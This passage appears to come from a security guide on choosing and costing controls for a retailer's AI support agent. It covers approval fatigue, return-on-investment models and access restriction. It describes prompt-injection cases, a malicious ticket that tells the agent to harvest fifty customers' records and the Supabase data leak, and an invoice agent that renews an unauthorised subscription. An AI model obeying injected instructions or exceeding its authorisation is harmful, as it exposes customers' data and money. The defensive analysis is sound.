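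Endpoint controls work on the retailer's own devices, where they could stop staff from uploading customer files to the service or block an unapproved browser extension. They miss data that flows directly from the retailer's cloud database to the vendor, because it never passes through an employee's laptop. For that connection, the retailer has to limit the account that the vendor's agent uses.

With the vendor's permission, the retailer can also do red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It could send hostile tickets to a trial account with invented customers. If an attack worked, the retailer couldn't fix the agent, but it could press the vendor to do so or disconnect the refund tool. It should repeat the tests regularly, since the vendor may change the system at any time.

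Some risk will remain, and an authorised manager can formally accept it. A useful record names the manager, describes the possible loss and sets a review date. Without a date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent. If the risk is too large to accept, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building in-house or narrowing the use case. The pharmaceutical company MSD narrowed the use case for its 75,000 employees by restricting agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own system by default.

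### Human approval uses up attention

Human approval looks highly practical because it needs little new technology. An engineer can add a button that a clerk must press before a payment goes through, but the clerk has limited attention for reviewing payments.

If the retailer's agent issues 100 refunds a day and a careful check takes two minutes, a clerk would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on checks. With 20 wrongful refunds a year among 36,500, the clerk would find one in every 1,825, or about one every 18 days. Few people would keep checking as carefully as they did at first when wrongful refunds are so rare.

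If the retailer required approval only above $500, perhaps five refunds a day would need it, and checking them would take ten minutes. If all 20 wrongful refunds were above that amount, one request in 91 would be wrongful, and the clerk would be more likely to stay alert. An attacker could still ask for $499, so the retailer would also need a fixed daily limit on smaller refunds.

IMDA warns about alert fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive after too many requests, but gives no measured rates. In the World Economic Forum survey, which covers a related use of AI, 41% of organisations said the need for a human to validate AI-generated security responses was a hurdle to using AI for defence. This shows that review takes effort, but not how quickly its quality declines.

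An organisation therefore has to measure fatigue among its own reviewers. IMDA proposes tracking response times and the override rate, which is the share of agent actions that reviewers reject or change. A very low override rate may mean that people are approving everything without looking. But even a perfect reviewer at the retailer would reject only about 0.05% of refunds, so the override rate alone could barely distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. The retailer would learn more by planting invalid refunds and by tracking response times, since a clerk who approves requests in three seconds is not spending two minutes on each.

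Two companies in IMDA's case studies require more human approval for riskier actions. Dayos, which automates business software, lets its agent handle 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a command can be permanent within a project, but the system requires approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

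Reviewers also need to know enough to disagree with the agent. A support clerk can judge whether a broken lamp deserves a refund but probably can't judge a database command. In a survey by ISC2 (2026), 80% of respondents said it was very important to establish when to override an AI's decisions. AmChamSG asked CSA for more guidance on what counts as "adequate" oversight of irreversible decisions, and on how people can oversee agents that act quickly. For the retailer, a reasonable minimum is that the clerk has the order history on screen, enough time to read it and no penalty for saying no.

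### When users go around a control

Slow approvals can also drive people away from the approved system. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it.

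The interviews do not show how often this happens, and AWS has a commercial interest in faster adoption of AI. But if the retailer's agent became too slow, a clerk with 40 open tickets would have an obvious reason to paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, where the retailer could not log or limit what the clerk shared.

A faster review can remove some of the temptation. The Brazilian bank Bradesco asks a set of questions about each project, including whether it involves personal data and whether a human must stay involved. According to Markovic, each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. A team with a harmless project should therefore quickly find out what it has to do.

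### Whether practicality favours weak controls

One objection to practicality scores is that a control can score well just because it is easy. The retailer could add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it never to reveal another customer's details. This would take five minutes, inconvenience nobody and score 5 on every question. Yet prompt-based defences did very badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. A manager who wanted quick progress could fill a plan with controls like this and leave the customer database exposed.

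A control that is difficult to use or maintain may also be less effective in practice. Suppose a strict control prevents 90% of leaks in the work it covers, but staff move 40% of their work to tools it does not cover. If the risk is spread evenly over the work, the control prevents only 54% of all leaks. A milder control that prevents 60% and covers all the work would do better. Similarly, a classifier that nobody retests may gradually stop catching current attacks while its dashboard still shows the original block rate.

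This reply is right about neglected and bypassed controls, but the sentence in the prompt would be a weak control even with perfect maintenance. The retailer should therefore estimate efficacy under the conditions it expects, including workarounds and missed maintenance, and should not let a high practicality score make up for a control that barely works. It should also avoid counting the same weakness twice. If the retailer has already lowered the classifier's expected efficacy because nobody will retest it, a low maintenance score is a reason to assign someone to retest it, and the efficacy estimate should rise once that person has started.

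## What a control costs and what it returns

A control can work well and suit the staff who maintain it, yet cost more than the losses it prevents. The purchase price is often a small part of the cost. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) recommends counting every cost from purchase to removal, including installation, running costs, training, and the false alarms and slower performance that the control causes. For an AI agent, the retailer should also count extra model usage and the legitimate work that the control blocks.

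### Delay, model usage and blocked work

Controls that run as ordinary code add little delay. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests Argus, which works outside the model and cuts off a harmful process or connection while the agent keeps running. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach at the start of a session, while a call to a language model takes several seconds. A small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) takes about 39 milliseconds to scan each tool response on an ordinary processor.

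Controls that make extra calls to a language model are slower and use more tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that replays parts of the agent's run to diagnose an injection. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, the defence raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the average token count from 4,654 to 11,698. CaMeL, the design that separates the agent's plan from untrusted data, took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent in the tests for *AttriGuard* (2026). A customer would notice an extra 20 seconds in a live chat but not when waiting for an email.

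If the retailer's agent used an extra 7,000 tokens on each of 2,000 tickets a day, it would use about 5.1 billion more tokens a year, costing about $10,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Some defences add far fewer tokens. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), four defences for an agent's memory increased token use on ordinary traffic by between 0% and 3%, and by 4.5% when used together.

Staff time can easily cost more than tokens. The hypothetical ticket classifier described earlier flags about 20 harmless tickets a day. If a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes on each, the false alarms cost about $24,000 a year.

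Blocked work is easy to overlook because no supplier sends a bill for it. Argus lowered agents' task completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which its developers describe as near zero. The same reduction at the retailer would send 14 more tickets a day to clerks. Handling them at ten minutes each would cost about $34,000 a year, more than three times the token bill above. Some defences rule out whole kinds of work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences could not handle tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a configuration file.

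Suppose the retailer estimates these yearly costs for two controls on its shortlist. Access restriction limits the agent to the ticket author's record, and data masking removes or replaces sensitive values before the agent sees them.

| Yearly cost | Access restriction | Data masking |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $0 | $20,000 |
| Set-up, spread over three years | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Maintenance and testing | $12,000 | $16,000 |
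| Extra computing | $0 | $2,000 |
| Tickets that go to clerks instead | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$40,000** | **$60,000** |

More than half the cost of restricting the agent's access comes from about ten tickets a day that it can no longer answer, such as questions about gifts. A budget that listed only suppliers' invoices would show no cost for this control.

### Annual loss expectancy and return on security investment

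ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the standard formulas in its guide *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012). The expected annual harm calculated earlier, $200,000 for leaks and $30,000 for wrongful refunds, is also called annual loss expectancy (ALE).

Return on security investment (ROSI) is the loss a control avoids, minus its cost, divided by its cost:

ROSI = (ALE × efficacy − cost) / cost

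Suppose access restriction would cut leak losses by 80% and masking would cut them by 60%.

| | Access restriction | Data masking |
|---|---|---|
| Leak loss avoided each year | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| Yearly cost | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Net benefit | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| **ROSI** | **300%** | **100%** |

Each figure is for one control used alone. The two savings add up to $280,000, more than the $200,000 at stake, so the retailer has to value a second control by how much it saves beyond the first.

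The same numbers show how far efficacy could fall short of the estimates before a control stopped paying for itself. Access restriction breaks even at a 20% cut in leak losses, and masking at 30%.

ROSI is a ratio, so it can favour small, cheap controls. If a $2,000 limit on refunds halved the $30,000 refund loss, its ROSI would be 650% but its net benefit only $13,000. A retailer that could afford just one control would do better with access restriction, which has a lower ROSI but a net benefit about nine times as large.

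The simple formula also ignores time. If access restriction took three months to install, it would avoid only $120,000 in its first year, and the first-year ROSI would fall to 200%. Stogner and Voicu consider ROSI adequate for projects that take less than a year to install or pay for themselves within one to two years. For longer projects they prefer net present value, which values a dollar saved three years from now at less than a dollar spent today.

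### The Gordon–Loeb model

ROSI evaluates a control with a fixed price. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend in total to protect a set of information.

In their model, an attack happens with probability *t* and succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs λ. Writing *L* for *t*λ, the expected loss is *vL*, which is $200,000 for the retailer's leak. If the company spends an extra *z* on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses *z* to maximise its expected net benefit:

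[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it did. The company should therefore stop spending when the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. This best amount, *z*\*, satisfies the first-order condition −*S*<sub>z</sub>(*z*\*, *v*)*L* = 1, where *S*<sub>z</sub> is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending.

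They solved the problem for two families of breach function, *v*/(α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup> and *v*<sup>α*z*+1</sup>, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If β = 1 and α = 0.0001 in the first family, spending $40,000 cuts the retailer's risk by 80%, as access restriction does. The best amount to spend is then about $34,700, which leaves an expected loss of $44,700. Raising spending from $40,000 to $50,000 would avoid only about $6,700 more in expected losses.

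Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best amount is always below *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. For the retailer's leak, that limit is about $74,000. The best amount is often much lower. With β = 1 in the first family, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

They also found that a more vulnerable system does not always justify more spending. In one example from the second family, with *L* at $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero when vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Above 70%, protection removes too little risk to justify its cost.

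*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the ceiling to every breach function in which each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. Suppose a company has spent the best amount, *z*\*, and an expected loss of *R* remains. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, or a share of 1/*R*. Each earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the original expected loss must have been at least *R* × *e*<sup>*z*\*/*R*</sup>. Spending as a fraction of the original loss is therefore at most (*z*\*/*R*) × *e*<sup>−*z*\*/*R*</sup>, which cannot exceed 1/*e*.

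The ceiling does not hold for every breach function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) considered threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. As the company approaches that point, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining risk, so it makes sense to keep spending. Willemson gave examples that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure could approach 100%.

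Real controls also come in fixed sizes. If the only available control cost $100,000 and removed 90% of the retailer's leak risk, it would avoid $180,000 a year and have a ROSI of 80%, yet its cost would exceed the 37% ceiling. Stogner and Voicu acknowledge that security spending comes in discrete amounts, but they still describe spending above the ceiling as almost never rational. These counterexamples show that the claim is too strong.

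The original model also treats the threat as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. The defender's best choice can then jump from spending nothing to spending as much as the full potential loss, perhaps because a partly protected system is still worth attacking.

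The retailer can apply the principle without choosing a breach function. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends stopping when the next block of spending would avoid less expected loss than it costs. Access restriction and masking together would cost $100,000, which is above the $74,000 ceiling. That is a good reason to check how much more loss the second control would avoid, but not enough to reject it.

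### Where the loss figures come from

All these calculations depend on the 10% leak probability and the $2,000,000 cost. Surveys of breached companies are the easiest source to find. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.99 million per breach, from an IBM-sponsored Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations. Using that average instead of the retailer's own estimate would raise the ROSI of access restriction from 300% to about 900%.

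The average breach cost is a poor substitute for a local estimate. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) uses a sample from 16 countries and 17 industries, and reports an average cost of $6.3 million per breach in financial services. IBM sells security products, so it benefits when breaches look expensive.

The survey also cannot be used to estimate the probability of a breach, because every organisation in it had already suffered one. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but this is a share of breached organisations, not the annual risk for a company that uses AI. The category of AI models and applications is also much broader than agents, and the most common causes of these breaches were weaknesses in surrounding systems, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services.

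Insurers see claims from many companies, but ENISA notes that actuarial data are hard to find because companies are reluctant to disclose incidents. An insurance quote can still provide a rough check on a company's own estimate. If an insurer offered to cover the whole $2,000,000 loss for $20,000 a year, or 1% of the loss, the retailer's 10% estimate would look far too high.

ENISA advises organisations to trust their own incident history over a vendor's study. This works for wrongful refunds, which the retailer sees about 20 times a year, but not for leaks. After two years without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. The retailer would need about 30 years without a leak to show that the rate was below one every ten years, and by then it would have replaced the agent many times.

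The record for agents is especially short, and the models, tools and attacks keep changing. Attacks also tend to come in bursts. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack makes another more likely for a while, and find that a company does better if it adjusts its spending as attacks arrive. At the retailer, a ticket that worked once might circulate online and produce ten more attempts the same week, so a steady 10% a year would describe the risk poorly.

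Expert estimates have to fill the gaps. Stogner and Voicu recommend structured interviews, a written record of each assumption, and calibration, which means training experts to give ranges that are as reliable as the experts claim. If a calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for 20 known quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. Before training, many people give ranges that are much too narrow.

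### Very large losses and harm to customers

Breach costs are usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose 98 of every 100 leaks cost $1 million and two cost $50 million. The average is about $2 million, but a sample of 20 leaks has a 67% chance of containing no $50 million leak. In that case, the sample average would be $1 million, about half the true average.

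A $50 million loss might also bankrupt the retailer, so the average loss does not fully describe the risk. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a company that cares only about expected value. A company facing ruin may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy fire insurance. Alongside the ROSI, the retailer should therefore estimate how likely a loss it could not survive would be with each control in place.

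The retailer's $2,000,000 figure also leaves out harm that the retailer doesn't pay for. If a stalker obtains a customer's address, most of the harm falls on the customer. Such costs, which economists call externalities, lead companies to spend too little on security. Suppose each leak costs customers another $1,000,000 that they never recover. The combined expected loss is then $300,000 a year. A control that cost $130,000 a year and cut leak losses by 60% would lose the retailer $10,000 a year but leave the retailer and its customers $50,000 a year better off in total.

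*Investing in Cybersecurity* includes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that counts these outside losses. Including them raises the retailer's 37% ceiling from $74,000 to $110,000. Regulation or liability can make a company pay for harm to others, but the calculation cannot. The retailer can at least list the harm to customers on a separate line, so that a manager who rejects a control sees who would be harmed.

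### Ranges instead of single numbers

A range shows how much of a result depends on guesswork. Suppose the retailer's experts give three possible values for each uncertain input:

| Input | Low (25% chance) | Middle (50% chance) | High (25% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly leak probability | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Cost of a leak | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $4,400,000 |
| Efficacy of access restriction | 65% | 80% | 95% |
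| Efficacy of masking | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The averages match the single figures used so far. A spreadsheet can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value from each row at random, calculates the return on each control, and repeats this thousands of times. With three values per row there are only 81 combinations, so the retailer can calculate the exact result instead.

If the inputs are independent, access restriction pays for itself in 69% of cases and masking in 58%. The ROSI of access restriction ranges from −87% to about 1,780%, which makes the original 300% look much less reliable. But access restriction has a higher net benefit than masking in 96% of cases, because the benefits of both depend on the same uncertain leak, and access restriction is cheaper and usually more effective.

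The combinations also show which estimate to improve. Within the assumed range, the efficacy of access restriction never determines whether it pays for itself. When it loses money, the leak risk is so low that it would still lose money at 95% efficacy. More attack tests would therefore not settle that decision, but a better estimate of the leak's probability or cost might.

These percentages describe uncertainty about expected losses, not what the retailer will observe. Even if the probability of a leak is exactly 10% a year, a retailer with no control has a 59% chance of going five years without one. Five years without a leak would therefore not show that the control had worked or that the retailer had wasted its money.

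*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) used Monte Carlo simulation to study language models in security operations centres, the teams that investigate security alerts. It calculated the probability of a profit and the size of the possible loss for each set-up. Most set-ups lost money. Profit depended mainly on how much work the model could do without a person, provided it was accurate enough to trust. The model's price mattered much less. These findings are relevant to the retailer if it plans to have a language model read the agent's logs.

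### The dispute over putting numbers on security

Managers often ask for a return on security investment (ROSI) figure, but Gelbstein (2015), in *Return on Security Investment*, notes that calculating one is controversial in information security. Critics object that it makes guesses look precise. ENISA reprints an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which a company estimates that an embarrassing incident would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is therefore $2,000. If the finance director thinks the incident would cost $10 million, the justified budget halves. If a vendor finds a source that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the budget rises tenfold. Nobody can prove either of them wrong, so anyone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it.

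Using ranges only partly addresses this criticism, since somebody has to choose the ranges too. A simulation with 10,000 runs may even make weak guesses look more scientific.

Defenders of quantification reply that an organisation without numbers still has to guess. A manager who puts masking ahead of access restriction is judging risk and cost, even if nobody writes the judgement down. If the retailer records that it expects ten tickets a day to go to clerks, it can count them after a month and correct the estimate. A colleague can also challenge a 10% leak probability more easily than a label such as "high risk".

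They also argue that a ranking only has to put the controls in the right order. This is a good argument when the controls address the same risk. If the true leak probability were 1%, access restriction would lose $24,000 a year and masking would lose $48,000. Both estimated returns would be badly wrong, but access restriction would still rank first.

The argument is weaker for controls that address different risks. At a 1% leak probability, the $2,000 refund limit would still have a net benefit of $13,000, so it would move ahead of access restriction. The order of these two controls therefore depends on the leak probability, which is the number the retailer knows least about.

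The retailer can deal with this by calculating the leak probability at which the ranking of the two controls changes. Access restriction has a higher net benefit than the refund limit whenever that probability is above about 3.3% a year. A manager may be unable to choose between 8% and 12% but still be fairly confident that the true figure is above 3.3%.

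## Restricting what an agent can access and do

Access restriction limits which data, tools and destinations an agent can reach and which actions it can take. It had a higher net benefit than data masking in 96% of the retailer's simulated cases, but those cases were based on the assumption that it would prevent 65% to 95% of leak losses. Whether that range is reasonable depends on how the limits work and what they do not cover.

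The usual rule for setting limits is least privilege, where an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Most employees have some access they never use, usually without harm. An agent's unused access is more dangerous because a stranger may be able to exploit it just by writing to the agent.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents whose use of tools was limited only by the model's judgement. It subjected four models to 500 attacks each in two agent designs. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so a casual attacker would succeed less often. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions.

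### Six limits on the support agent

The retailer can restrict its agent by answering six questions:

| Question | Broad access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Which records? | All 500,000 customers | The ticket author's record |
| Which tools? | Everything the connected systems offer | Four named tools |
| Read or write? | Both | Reads records, writes only replies and refunds |
| Which destinations? | Any email or web address | The author's registered email address and the payment provider |
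| For how long? | A password that never expires | Five minutes per ticket |
| On whose behalf? | A shared employee account | The agent's own account, acting for one customer |

Row-level permissions control which records the agent can read. The database adds a condition to every query, so even a request for all customers returns only the row that matches the verified customer number. Some companies go further and give an agent its own data. In a case study from IMDA, Stability Solutions lets its internal agents read as much company information as possible, but its public-facing agent has a separate memory with a specially selected dataset. A separate dataset suits an agent that answers general questions, but the retailer's agent needs live customer records.

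The retailer needs an allowlist of tools, which means the agent can use only the tools on the list. A list of forbidden tools would be riskier because the agent could use any tool that nobody had thought to forbid. This matters for ready-made connectors, which can include many tools the agent doesn't need. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *AI Agent Security*, the head of an agent security company estimates that a connector for the sales software Salesforce might offer 40 or 50 tools. The retailer's agent needs only four: read a ticket, look up a record, send a reply and issue a refund.

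Organisations should grant read and write access separately. The agent needs to read delivery addresses but not change them, and a hijacked agent with write access could redirect parcels. IMDA advises against write access to tables in sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

Outbound network limits control where an agent can send data. A firewall around the agent's server can block every connection except those to a few approved systems, so the agent can't upload a file to a stranger's website. Email needs a separate rule because the approved mail server can deliver to anyone. The mail software should take the recipient's address from the customer record and ignore any address the agent supplies.

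Time limits depend on credentials, the passwords or digital keys that a program uses to access another system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that each cover a particular task and system. When a ticket arrives, the surrounding software would create a task token that records the agent, the customer and the permitted purpose. It would then exchange the token for a narrower credential that works only on the order database and soon expires. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the same idea to a banking agent, whose permission to send money covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds.

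Credential expiry alone is a weak control, because a hijacked agent can make fifty lookups in a few seconds. Its main benefit is that a stolen credential soon becomes useless. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel credentials it has already passed to another service, so OpenAI advises organisations to be able to both stop the agent and cancel those credentials.

The last question, on whose behalf the agent acts, addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad authority for somebody who lacks it. The support agent does this when it reads fifty records for a customer who may see only his own. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) extends the protection to groups of agents with a rule that untrusted agents can use only the least sensitive tools, even through a trusted agent.

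The system that holds the data or money should enforce limits on an agent's access and actions wherever possible. A check in the database covers requests from a forgotten script or a second connector, which a check in the agent's software would miss if it monitors only one route. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment service should enforce a cap on refunds.

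### One malicious ticket, before and after

In the earlier example, the last paragraph of a ticket about a late parcel instructs the agent to look up fifty other customers and paste their details into its reply. With broad access, the agent finds the sender's order and then makes fifty more lookups, which the database allows because the agent's account may read every record. Although every system works as its engineers configured it, the agent writes a reply containing fifty addresses and the mail server sends it.

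Now suppose the retailer has limited lookups to the customer who wrote the ticket. The help-desk software confirms that the customer has logged in as customer 48213 and attaches that number to the task. The injection still fools the agent into requesting the same fifty records, but the database returns fifty empty results, so the reply can contain only the customer's own details. Fifty empty results on one ticket are also a much clearer sign of an attack than a classifier flagging the ticket's wording.

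The rule depends on knowing who wrote the ticket. If the retailer accepts tickets by email, an attacker can forge a customer's address and ask for that customer's order history. Sending replies only to the registered address solves most of this problem, because the attacker does not receive the answer. An attacker who has stolen the customer's login and email account can still read that one record.

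In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a very similar attack on Supabase, a database service. As Willison (2025) describes it, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains hidden instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), those instructions could make the assistant copy private data into a text field that the attacker could see. The database had row-level permissions, but the assistant used an administrative account that bypassed them. The retailer should therefore test its rule with the agent's actual account, because a test with an ordinary customer's account would miss this mistake.

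If the rule worked perfectly, a malicious ticket could expose almost nothing, and leak losses would fall by close to 100%. The retailer's central estimate is 80%, which allows for exempt accounts, stolen logins and configuration errors. That seems reasonable if an organisation tests the rule, but too optimistic otherwise.

### Reachable surface and blast radius

OpenAI offers three concepts for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent could read, change or contact with its access. The effective blast radius is how much harm the agent could still do with the organisation's controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

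Refunds show how reachable surface, maximum completed effect and blast radius differ. Suppose the payment provider lets an agent refund any order, but a clerk must approve refunds above $500. Once smaller refunds total $2,000, the payment service blocks any more until a clerk has reviewed them. The reachable surface includes every order, and the maximum completed effect is $2,000 in wrongful refunds. The blast radius may be larger, because a tired clerk might approve the first $2,000 without checking and allow another $2,000 to go out.

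Approving an agent's replies is a poor substitute for limiting what it can read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad message from going out, but the agent has already read sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route. If the retailer's agent has already loaded fifty addresses, it might put them in the note attached to a refund that is too small for a clerk to review. The addresses may also remain in logs. To prevent leaks, the retailer should rank the lookup limit above approval of replies.

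Blast radius is also useful when the retailer can't estimate the likelihood of an attack. Nobody knows how many malicious tickets will arrive next year, but an engineer can count the records that one ticket could expose. Reducing that count from 500,000 to one is an improvement however many malicious tickets arrive.

### Experiments with permission systems

Researchers have tested systems that check an agent's tool calls against written permissions. Unlike most security evidence, these experiments compare the same agent on the same tasks with and without the checks.

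*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with a policy, a set of rules about tools and the arguments (values) the agent passes to them. A rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called Alice. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about rules, then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically, while those that widen it need approval.

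With GPT-4o, the policies cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained useful on both benchmarks. Their main tests automatically approved every change that widened a policy, to imitate a careless user. Most of the attacks that still worked on Agent Security Bench used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

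The team also tried three attacks designed to make the policy writer grant extra permissions, and these raised the success rate only slightly. However, two of the three used fixed wording, so this was a weaker test than the searches that broke most of the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand. Their system, AGENTCAP, issues a signed permission for each tool call after checking, among other things, that the agent has completed any required earlier steps and that sensitive arguments come from a trusted source. They tested it on 949 AgentDojo attacks and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful actions and data theft:

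| Benchmark and model | Attack success without → with policy | User's task completed under attack without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

The zeros probably don't come from the permissions alone. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o under the same policies, so GPT-5.4 must have resisted some that the policies would have let through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not use adaptive attackers. They also had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. The retailer has past tickets to work from, but no complete list of what customers will ask.

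*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports that no unauthorised action got through in its first tests, but the policy used the same labels that graded the results. The tests therefore showed that the system enforced its policy, but not that anyone could write a correct policy in advance. The researchers repeated the attacks with a hand-written policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unauthorised action got through. This is useful but limited reassurance, because the same group wrote both policies.

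Results are weaker for agents with more powerful tools. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a rule-based check before each action lowered attack success from 98.3% to 43.6% across 117 attacks. Much of the remaining reduction came from an operating-system sandbox, which limits what a program can read or change, whatever commands the agent gives it. In a rerun of the 66 attacks relevant to the sandbox, 7.6% succeeded. An organisation whose agent runs commands on a server should plan for both controls. The retailer's agent needs a sandbox much less because it has only four narrow tools.

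### IBM's figure on missing access controls

Advocates of access restriction can also cite breach surveys. According to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), 97% of the organisations that reported a breach of AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. In the newer edition, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the figure was 92% among the roughly one in five organisations that reported an attack on AI models or applications.

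Neither percentage shows that access controls work. If 92% of all companies that use AI lacked them, about 92% of the victims would lack them too, even if the controls did nothing. Measuring efficacy requires comparing the incident rate among companies with the controls to the rate among similar companies without them.

The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison between organisations with and without an AI incident. Only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, and 92% of those with an AI incident lacked controls. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly half of the organisations without an AI incident lacked controls. But the questions are worded differently, and an organisation that has just had an incident may judge its earlier controls more harshly. Every organisation in the study had also suffered a breach of some kind.

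Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the sample was not random and that organisations reported on their own controls. It also notes that the report's definition of access controls includes multifactor login, which would not stop a malicious ticket.

The access-software company Teleport (2026) interviewed 205 security and platform leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, against 17% of those with least-privilege controls. Among organisations that relied heavily on passwords and other long-lived credentials, 67% had incidents, against 47% of those that relied on them little.

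These gaps may reflect a real benefit, but companies that restrict access probably do many other things well too. Some respondents may have realised that their AI had too much access only because of an incident. Teleport also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells access controls. The controlled experiments give the retailer better evidence for its efficacy estimate than either survey, and a test on its own agent would be better still.

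### Harm within the agent's permissions

Access rules don't stop an agent from taking an allowed action when it shouldn't. For example, an agent that is permitted to issue refunds may refund a customer who invents a convincing story about a broken lamp.

Two limits reduce the damage. These are a ceiling on amounts and a check on where an argument in a tool call came from, which AGENTCAP calls provenance. In its banking tests, a payment could go only to a recipient who appeared in a trusted source, so an account number that appeared only in a malicious document was not accepted. The retailer can apply the same idea by refunding only the card used for the order, never a card number given in a ticket.

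Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policies did not protect in this way. Others aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes the same limitation in Progent, which checks tool calls but not text. A hijacked support agent could therefore still promise a customer a discount that doesn't exist. Access restrictions can't prevent such messages, but filters and spot checks on replies can catch some of them.

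The scope of a task can also be hard to express as a permission. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to expire. The supplier and the amount are both within its payment limits, so it could renew the subscription even though nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract. Allowing the agent to pay only invoices with a matching purchase order would prevent the renewal.

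### Combinations of harmless tools

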